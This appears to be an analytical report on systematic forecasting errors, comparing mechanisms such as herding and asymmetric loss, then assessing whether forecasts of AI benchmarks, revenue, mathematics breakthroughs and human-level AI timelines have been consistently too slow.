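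When people decide in sequence, as in Scharfstein and Stein's model, a misleading early signal can lead everyone to make the same error, but that error can go in either direction. A field with a lot of herding should therefore have long runs of errors across many topics, some too high and others too low. Herding can explain one-sided errors on a single topic only if something else, such as an outdated norm, pushes forecasts to that side.

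Rewards for standing out don't bias the average forecast in one direction either. In the prize example, the average forecast is 2.1%, which equals the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes because the individuals' exaggerations cancel out.

One comparison suggests that reputation had little to do with the errors in interest rate forecasts. The SPF publishes its panelists' forecasts without their names, while Blue Chip discloses who made each forecast. If people leaned to one side to protect their reputations, the bias should be larger in Blue Chip. But in Bordalo and colleagues' figures for the ten-year yield three quarters ahead, the SPF consensus was 0.49 percentage points too high on average and the Blue Chip consensus was 0.44 too high. For the three-month bill rate, the errors were 0.54 and 0.52. Some firms may give both surveys the same numbers, though, which would weaken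 the comparison.

### Unequal costs of error

Forecasters may also err in one direction deliberately, because erring in the other would have worse consequences for them. For example, a power company risks a blackout if it underestimates demand but only has some idle plants if it overestimates it.

Suppose a forecaster with an accurate view of the future faces a penalty of u for each unit by which a forecast is too low and o for each unit by which it is too high. The forecast with the lowest expected penalty is the value that the outcome will fall below with probability u / (u + o). If the penalties are equal, this is the median. If the penalty for being too low is three times as large, it is the 75th percentile, so the forecast will be too high three-quarters of the time. The forecaster would not forecast differently after seeing this record of one-sided errors.

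Forecasters who consider forecasting too low three times as bad as forecasting too high by the same amount would report the 75th percentile of the outcomes they expect, not the median. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the 75th percentile is about 0.67 standard deviations above the median. The errors in SPF forecasts of the ten-year yield had a standard deviation of 0.74 points, so these forecasts would be about 0.5 points too high on average. The actual average was 0.49, so a moderate imbalance in how forecasters weigh the two errors could account for the whole bias.

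Bordalo and colleagues reject this explanation because it should apply to more than interest rates. The consensus forecasts they studied had average errors that were not significantly different from zero for most variables. For unemployment, the average error was 0.00 points. The same panelists forecast all these variables, and it is hard to see why errors in one direction would be worse for them than errors in the other only when they forecast interest rates.

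If forecasters deliberately aim high or low because one kind of miss is worse than the other, the margin they leave should be larger when the future is more uncertain and should not shrink with experience. The error should keep its direction for as long as that kind of miss remains worse. Interest rate forecasts went from too high to far too low in 2022, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed preference for high forecasts.

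### The signatures compared

The mechanisms can operate together and produce similar patterns in the errors. A positive slope in a regression of errors on revisions could come from slow learning, information rigidity or herding toward an old consensus. An analyst therefore needs to examine several features of the errors to tell the mechanisms apart.

| Mechanism | Signature in the errors | What determines the direction |
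|---|---|---|
| Mean-reversion prior with slow learning | Same-sign errors that grow with the horizon and fade over years or decades | Forecasts are too high if the quantity has settled below the old norm, and too low if it has settled above |
| Anchoring on the latest value | The gap between the forecast and the latest value predicts the error; errors share a sign when the quantity trends and tend to alternate when it fluctuates | Forecasts are too low while the quantity rises, and too high while it falls |
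| Information rigidity | Consensus errors have the same sign as the latest revision and fade within a year or two | The direction of recent news |
| Exponential growth bias | The percentage shortfall grows with the horizon and the growth rate, and starting from newer data does not remove it | Forecasts are too low for as long as exponential growth continues |
| Herding | Forecasts cluster closely, and outcomes tend to be further from the consensus than the individual forecast is | Herding has no direction of its own; forecasters share whatever error the group began with |
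| Rewards for standing out | Forecasts spread widely, and outcomes tend to fall on the consensus side of each individual forecast | The exaggerations largely cancel in the consensus |
| Unequal costs of error | A steady average error that grows with uncertainty and does not fade with experience | Forecasters lean toward the cheaper mistake |

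## Have forecasts of AI capabilities been too slow?

Since 2021, most scored forecasts of AI capabilities have underestimated progress, most clearly in mathematics, programming and the revenue of AI companies. This record is much shorter than the record of forecasts for interest rates or solar power. Accuracy also varied between panels, and one made up largely of people who already expected rapid progress came close on several test scores for 2025.

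Many of these forecasts concern benchmarks, which are sets of problems that researchers give to AI models. The score is usually the percentage of problems a model solves. Forecasters predict the best score that any model will have reached by a certain date.

### Early contests

In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group ran a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate predictions. Participants forecast the best score on each of four benchmarks as of June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. These are the results for the first year, with errors in percentage points.

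| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | Specialized knowledge, by multiple choice | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | Recognizing what happens in a video | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognizing images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when participants made their forecasts, and they expected it to reach 52% in 2025. AI almost reached that score in 2022. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the combined forecast's 90% confidence intervals.

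Timing explains some of the MATH error. The 50.3% result came out on June 30, 2022, the day the forecasts fell due, and a deadline one day earlier would have made the miss much smaller. The contest also paid participants only about $20 per question on average, and Hypermind's software sometimes stopped them from entering wide ranges. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026, with no limit on the range. They gave AI only about a one-in-four chance of beating 50.3% by then.

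Forecasts on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, showed no overall bias toward slow or fast progress. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the site, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Metaculus combines its users' predictions for each question into one probability distribution. If the combined forecasts are unbiased, about as many outcomes should land in the top tenth of these distributions as in the bottom tenth, whereas outcomes should bunch near the top if the forecasts are too slow. Across the 69 questions, the outcomes were spread evenly.

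Errors in opposite directions had canceled out, much as they did in the Bank of Korea's inflation forecasts. Benchmark scores tended to beat the forecasts, while computing power and the number of new AI papers fell short of them. The difference between benchmarks and the other categories was statistically significant. Some of the other questions had little to do with what AI can do, such as those about a ranking of supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. The Metaculus result is therefore evidence against a general tendency to underestimate everything connected with AI, but it fits the contest's finding that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores.

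### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on the subjects in question, and others were superforecasters, people picked for their excellent records in forecasting tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, including four on AI.

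The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the outcomes that occurred. QuALITY is a benchmark of questions about long texts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for high school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
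| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Suppose each figure is the probability of doing at least that well. If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' answers would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But the outcomes all depended on progress in language models, so anyone who underestimated that progress would probably miss on every question. If one breakthrough would bring about all four, the chance of them all happening could be as high as that of the least likely one, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. For the experts, the same calculations give between 1 in 500 and 1 in 12. The superforecasters' record is poor on either assumption, but moderately bad luck could explain the experts' record.

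The MATH score jumped to 50% while the tournament was under way. Anyone who answered after June 2022 could have known that forecasters had just underestimated scores on MATH and MMLU by a wide margin, yet both again rose faster than either group expected.

### The 2025 survey

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) surveyed 421 people between November 30, 2024, and January 20, 2025, about how AI would progress during 2025. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 is the level of human experts.

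| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 |
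| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 |

The forecasts were too low four times and too high once. A sign test treats all 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of five errors as equally likely. Six patterns have at least four forecasts too low (five with exactly four, one with all five), and another six have at least four too high, so the two-sided p-value is 12/32, or 0.375. An unbiased panel would get a split at least this uneven more than one time in three.

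Five questions are too few for this test to detect a bias at the usual threshold, since even five misses on the same side give a p-value of 0.06. The split is also very sensitive to small changes in scoring. If the FrontierMath score had been one point lower, the split would have been three to two.

Forecasters also made larger errors when they underestimated progress than when they overestimated it. Cybench scores rose by 47 points when forecasters expected 27, and OSWorld scores rose by 48 when they expected about 36. SWE-bench Verified scores rose by 26 points when they expected 33. The OSWorld figures are hard to compare over time, though, because its developers changed most of the tasks in a July update.

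The panel's FrontierMath forecast, which looks like its best, combines two groups of respondents who were wrong in opposite directions. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it solved 24% of FrontierMath. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025), that score was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. People who answered afterward predicted a score that was somewhat too high.

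The panel also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The first two forecasts were reasonable, but the third was another underestimate.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 FRI started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel's forecasts of benchmark scores have been much too low.

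Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, panelists forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

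That result came from a set of only 15 problems. The four leading models had each solved one when FRI wrote the question, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Together, those four models had solved three different problems, so ability probably improved less than the scores did. Still, FRI says the final answer to the question for 2026 cannot be below 33%, more than twice the median forecast.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, joined the panel in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared his forecasts and the panel's with what had happened by October 2026. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more than most panelists expected. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026.

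The AI Digest respondents had also forecast FrontierMath, more than six months before Todd did. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, higher than Todd's forecast for the end of 2026. Panels forecasting the same benchmark can therefore differ a great deal depending on who is on them.

Todd reports smaller errors in forecasts of how people use AI. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%. Most forecasters also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

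### Time horizons

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the software tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% time horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person five hours.

LEAP asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With over seven months of the year left, the record had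 already risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that experts expected. Todd had forecast 6 hours, and in October he thought that forecast was on track.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher now at METR, had expected faster progress than most people and placed third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026, when the longest 50% time horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, Cotra forecast on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, and that pace would have brought the record to somewhat under 20 hours.

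Cotra withdrew the forecast less than two months later. In February, METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that time horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. The January forecast implied 2.3 doublings, from about 5 hours to 24, and the new guess implied more than 4.3, from 5 to over 100, so Cotra nearly doubled the expected pace of progress after one new model.

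The evidence for the revision was noisy. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true figure might have been barely higher than the previous record. METR had only 19 tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra doubted that METR could write enough long tasks to measure the best models through the end of the year. If she is right, nobody will be able to score either forecast precisely.

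In January, Cotra had also listed five concrete tasks that AI would probably manage by the end of 2026 and five that it probably would not, giving each prediction about an 80% chance of being right. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews the predictions as of August 13. AI had clearly done two of the five likely tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably done a third, making a simple visual novel. Cotra thought AI had also done one of the five unlikely tasks in spirit, by producing research good enough for a top mathematics journal.

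Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than predicted. AI was far ahead of the forecast in mathematics and roughly on track in video and event planning, but it was nowhere near organizing a wedding. These results are rough because Cotra relied partly on AI models to judge whether AI had done each task. Cotra also notes that AI tends to find tasks easier when they are easy to specify, as these were.

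### Open problems in mathematics

One of forecasters' largest errors was about how soon AI would solve famous open problems. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. According to Todd, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences answered the December 2024 round. The survey asked when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The median answer was about 2054.

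AI solved a Millennium problem in 2026. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on November 20. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematical arguments. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

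The researchers' median was therefore about 28 years too late. When a forecast of a date is too slow, its error is negative, because the event happens before the predicted year.

A forecaster whose median date is 2054 may still think there is a fair chance of a solution within two years, so we can't judge from the median alone how much an early solution should surprise them. The LEAP panel gave probabilities, which are easier to judge. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Spread evenly over the 15 years from 2026, that is 4 percentage points a year. Todd's own estimate was 7% by the end of 2027. Experts differed widely, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a chance by 2040 of 81% for the most confident quarter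 and 30% for the least confident.

A single solution could have been luck, since events with a probability of 4% or 7% sometimes happen, but AI solved many other problems in the same year. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. In *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, the Dutch mathematicians Brune and van Erven (2026) list the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry, among the problems AI has helped settle. Todd could name few people who had predicted such progress. One was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who did so in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed Schmidt's forecast as fantasy.

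### Company revenue

Forecasters have also underestimated AI companies' revenue. The AI Digest respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the respondents who gave an 80% range for this question had the true value inside it, compared with 87% for SWE-bench Verified.

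The forecasts were too low partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure. It listed revenue as $4.7 billion, a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, while Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seemed to expect revenue to double or triple each year. But even tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

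Cotra's forecast of about $17 billion in AI revenue for the end of 2025 was too low, even though most of Cotra's benchmark forecasts were too high. A forecaster can overestimate how fast AI models will improve and still underestimate how much customers will pay for them.

Forecasts for 2026 have been too low as well. Todd reports that LEAP's superforecasters expected $90 billion in annualized revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of the year, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026, however, may prove too high.

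### Experts and superforecasters

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than domain experts did on all four AI questions. Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

By late 2025 experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to most LEAP questions, and where they differed, experts usually expected more progress. By spring 2026 superforecasters expected as much progress as experts, and more on some questions. The median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

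Overall, Todd thinks superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. He thinks only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. AI expertise was not enough to ensure an accurate forecast, since the researchers who gave 2054 for an open mathematics problem had all published at leading AI conferences.

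In the 2025 panel, too, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. But almost everyone on that panel expected rapid progress by general standards, so this comparison is weak evidence of how they would have scored against, say, the superforecasters of 2022.

### How strong is the evidence of bias?

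Many of the recent misses are on forecasts whose deadlines have not passed, and this skews the count. A forecast that the best score will be 14% at the end of 2026 is proved too low as soon as a model scores 33%, but a forecast that is too high cannot be proved wrong until the year ends, because a better model could still be released in December. Anyone who scores forecasts early will therefore find mostly underestimates, even if the panel is unbiased. Todd's October review and Cotra's March review both have this problem.

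The 2021 contest's first year, the 2022 tournament and the 2025 survey together contain 13 questions about AI benchmarks or Olympiads whose forecast dates have passed. Forecasts were too low on 11 of them and too high on two. If the errors were independent, the two-sided p-value would be about 0.02, fairly good evidence of bias.

The questions are not independent, because many of them track the same underlying process. The same companies train the models that set the records on all these benchmarks, and a better model usually scores higher on most of them. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey are strongly correlated across models. The 2021 contest and the 2022 tournament both included MATH and MMLU. Revenue is linked to the same process, since companies earn more when their models can do more.

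If each contest counts as one observation, all three lean in the same direction, which would happen one time in four with an unbiased forecaster. The evidence for bias may be even weaker than that, because the recent misses could all come from a single surprise. Todd says he underestimated progress largely because he was unsure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last.

The strongest evidence of bias is that forecasters kept underestimating benchmark scores after earlier misses had become public. The MATH result came out in June 2022, and forecasters in the 2022 tournament still underestimated MATH scores. In September 2025, FRI published a paper showing that its experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three benchmarks. Two to three months later, the median expert on FRI's new panel gave forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro that a model exceeded within weeks.

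## Do predicted dates for human-level AI keep moving in one direction?

Most published dates for human-level AI are earlier now than they were in 2020, but they have not always moved earlier. Some survey dates moved later between 2016 and 2022, and many forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier in 2026.

Researchers cannot yet score these timelines as Epoch AI scored benchmark forecasts, because human-level AI has not arrived. If it arrived in 2030, a median date of 2047 would look too late, but nobody could call that date too early until 2047 had passed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Researchers can still test whether forecasters revise their dates in a predictable direction.

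### What a good forecaster's revisions look like

In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a test of forecast efficiency, which checks whether one revision to a forecast of an event helps predict the next. If forecasters use all the available information, earlier revisions should not predict later ones, because each new forecast already allows for whatever the last revision implied.

The test follows from a rule of probability. Today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is:

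today's probability = P(good news) × probability after good news + P(bad news) × probability after bad news

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that human-level AI will arrive by 2040, and thinks there is a 25% chance of a breakthrough next year that would raise their estimate to 70%. Without a breakthrough, the estimate must fall to 30%, since 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 30 = 40. If the forecaster would still say 40% after a year without a breakthrough, today's estimate is too low and should be 47.5%. In general, forecasters who expect their estimate to be higher next year, on average across the possible outcomes, should raise it now.

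The average revision should therefore be zero, but upward and downward revisions need not be equally common. In the example, the forecast falls by 10 points three times out of four and rises by 30 points the rest of the time. A careful forecaster can thus make several small revisions in one direction before making a large one in the other.

A forecaster's median date for human-level AI can keep moving later even if the forecaster makes no mistake. Suppose human-level AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year until it does. The median date is then always about 13.5 years away, so a forecaster who says mid-2039 at the start of 2026 will correctly say mid-2049 at the start of 2036 if it has not arrived.

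In this example, the probability that human-level AI arrives by the end of 2040 does follow the rule. At the start of 2026 it is 54%. There is a 40% chance that AI arrives by 2036, which would raise the probability to 100%. There is a 60% chance that it doesn't, which would leave a 23% chance of arrival in the remaining five years. The weighted average is 0.40 × 100 + 0.60 × 23, or 54%.

Human-level AI has not arrived, and the passing of time rules out the earliest possible dates, so some drift toward later predictions is normal. Predictions that keep moving earlier are harder to dismiss, because forecasters must have received enough news pointing to earlier arrival to outweigh that drift.

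### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly identical questions several times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results through 2023. The surveys asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The table shows the years by which respondents as a group gave a 50% chance.

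| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The predicted date for AI to perform every task moved one year earlier and then another 13 years earlier. Two revisions in the same direction are weak evidence of one-sided error, since an efficient forecaster whose revisions were equally likely to go either way would produce them half the time. In the same surveys, the predicted date for AI to perform every occupation moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier.

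The 2023 revision also followed a surprise, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. An efficient forecaster would make a large revision after large news. The surveys also covered narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 such tasks and later for 11. But of the 18 tasks already in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys than in 2016. After six or seven years, researchers thought these milestones were further away than they had expected them to be by then.

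An older survey makes the long-run direction even less clear. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013. The median estimate was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050, and the 2047 date from 2023 falls in that range. But Müller and Bostrom used a looser definition, which required a machine only to do most human professions as well as a typical person. Their respondents would presumably have given a later date under the stricter 2023 definition.

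AI has since solved a famous open problem in mathematics, which the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 round had not expected until about 2054. A machine that outperforms people at every task must be able to do mathematics too, so researchers who saw mathematics as one of the last obstacles now have reason to expect such a machine sooner. The next survey's dates will probably be earlier. Old survey dates are therefore a poor guide to what researchers think today, though this predictable revision does not count against the researchers, because they answered before the news came out.

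### How much of the movement is real?

Small changes in wording can move these dates by more than a decade. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought the chance of arrival would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of arrival within a set number of years, such as 10, 20 or 40. In 2023 the first group's answers implied a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 17 years, and the second group's implied 34 years. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year revision between surveys.

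Wording cannot explain the revision, because both surveys used the same mix of questions. Grace and colleagues also found that the change among respondents who named years was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001). The change between surveys is therefore more trustworthy than the dates themselves, which depend on wording.

The choice between tasks and occupations matters even more. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do nearly every occupation, yet the 2023 dates are 69 years apart. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the two questions, took the median across respondents instead of the average, and got 2073. Adamczewski also found that the task date was reported far more widely than the occupation date. Someone who followed the news would therefore have seen the task date, which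 moved steadily earlier, and probably not the occupation date, which at first moved later.

The people answering also changed. In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences. In 2023 it invited authors from six venues, and the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the new venues held similar views to those from the original two, so the larger sample probably did not cause the shift. But Nordhaus's test assumes a single forecaster who remembers the previous forecast, whereas a survey median can drift because different people reply, even if nobody changes their mind.

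### Metaculus and the expert panel

Metaculus users can revise a forecast at any time, so shifts can appear between surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the site's dates for general AI went from 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025. The passage of time accounts for only a few years of that change. According to 80,000 Hours' *What happened with AI in 2024?*, the combined forecast at the end of 2024 was that the first "general" AI system would arrive in 2031. However, the group of people forecasting on Metaculus also changes, and its questions define general AI by specific tests, which may be easier to pass than outperforming people at everything.

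Surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power agree that dates have moved earlier, but they are less independent than the same review argues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it claims. The people who answer surveys, bet on markets and choose the inputs of models all read the same news, and many read one another. Several panels of economists made nearly identical errors about interest rates for the same reason.

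In April and May 2026, members of the expert panel LEAP estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. LEAP defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a highly skilled professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median estimate was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. Panelists then predicted the year this would happen, assuming it would. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

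These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees. For the overall probability to reach 50%, the probability given eventual agreement must reach 50/80, or 62.5%. Experts gave 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so 62.5% falls around 2057, about seven years after the conditional median. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from different questions. The panel's 2050 is not directly comparable with the 2047 from AI Impacts, because the two dates have different conditions and definitions.

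LEAP had not published an earlier date for this definition, so there is no revision to test. It did repeat a question about AI's overall impact by 2040, rated on a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The same 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, so changes in the sample don't affect the comparison. Over nine months, the average expected rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Individual changes of more than a point went both ways, with about 15% of participants raising their rating and 11% lowering it.

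Another of the panel's questions was flawed. In 2025 LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and panelists predicted what share of the panel would choose each one as the best match at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the answers as probabilities, for example a 23% chance of rapid progress. It reworded its report after critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is certain that 30% of panelists will pick the slow scenario gives the same answer as someone who is barely confident of it.

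Critics also objected that even the slow scenario required a lot of progress, such as AI that could do half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person about eight hours, so panelists who expected less had no option that fit their view. The AGI question avoids the first problem because panelists gave an actual probability. But its outcome still depends on what panelists will believe, and they may disagree about whether AGI exists long after some of them think it does.

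### Biological anchors

Models based on computing power derive dates from explicit assumptions, so readers can trace a revision to the input that caused it. The best-known example is the "biological anchors" model that Ajeya Cotra drafted in 2020 while at Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation is needed to train an AI system that could transform the economy, using reference points from biology such as the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. The model projected when someone could afford that much computation, and Cotra's median date was around 2050.

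The projection depends on how fast three things grow: spending on the largest training runs, the computation a dollar buys, and the efficiency of algorithms, which lets developers get the same result with less computation. If each grows at a steady rate, the waiting time is:

years = log(computation needed / computation affordable now) / log(spending growth × hardware growth × algorithm growth)

Suppose human-level AI needs a million times the computation that is affordable now, and that spending grows 1.5-fold a year while hardware and algorithms each improve 1.3-fold. Together these rates give growth of about 2.5-fold a year and a wait of about 15 years. If the true rates are 2, 1.4 and 2, growth is 5.6-fold a year and the wait is about 8 years. If one rate had been too low and another too high, the errors would have partly canceled.

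Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found that the errors in Cotra's model shared a direction instead of canceling, and that progress in algorithms in particular had been much faster than the model assumed. Cotra had already moved to a median of about 2040 in 2022, and revised further toward faster progress in 2026. This single forecaster's revisions look more like a predictable pattern than the survey dates do. But the model became famous partly because it came early in a period of rapid progress, and a forecaster who starts before a surprise will naturally revise toward it.

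### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

The AI Futures Project has revised its predicted dates in both directions. Its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) depicts superhuman AI arriving in 2027. In a note added in November 2025, the group explained that 2027 was its most likely year at publication and that its medians were somewhat later. By the start of 2026, the medians were later still.

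Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes how he prepared a video on why so many experts' timelines had lengthened, and how opinion reversed before he released it. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and said it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later he called them powerful alien tools.

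Wiblin points out that the underlying trend had not slowed. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from about 40 benchmarks, had been rising two to three times faster since September 2024 than before. If that is right, forecasters overreacted to disappointing news in 2025 and then had to reverse their revisions. Overreaction would also fail Nordhaus's test, because a revision that is too large tends to be followed by a reversal, just as one that is too small tends to be followed by another in the same direction.

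In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's main milestone was the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The table gives the median dates of two members of the group, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
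| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons for the April change. METR's time horizons were growing faster than the group had assumed, so Kokotajlo cut his estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, after seeing how capable Claude Opus 4.6 was. A threefold reduction saves about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at four months each. So the revision came partly from a lower estimate of the time horizon required, and not only from faster progress.

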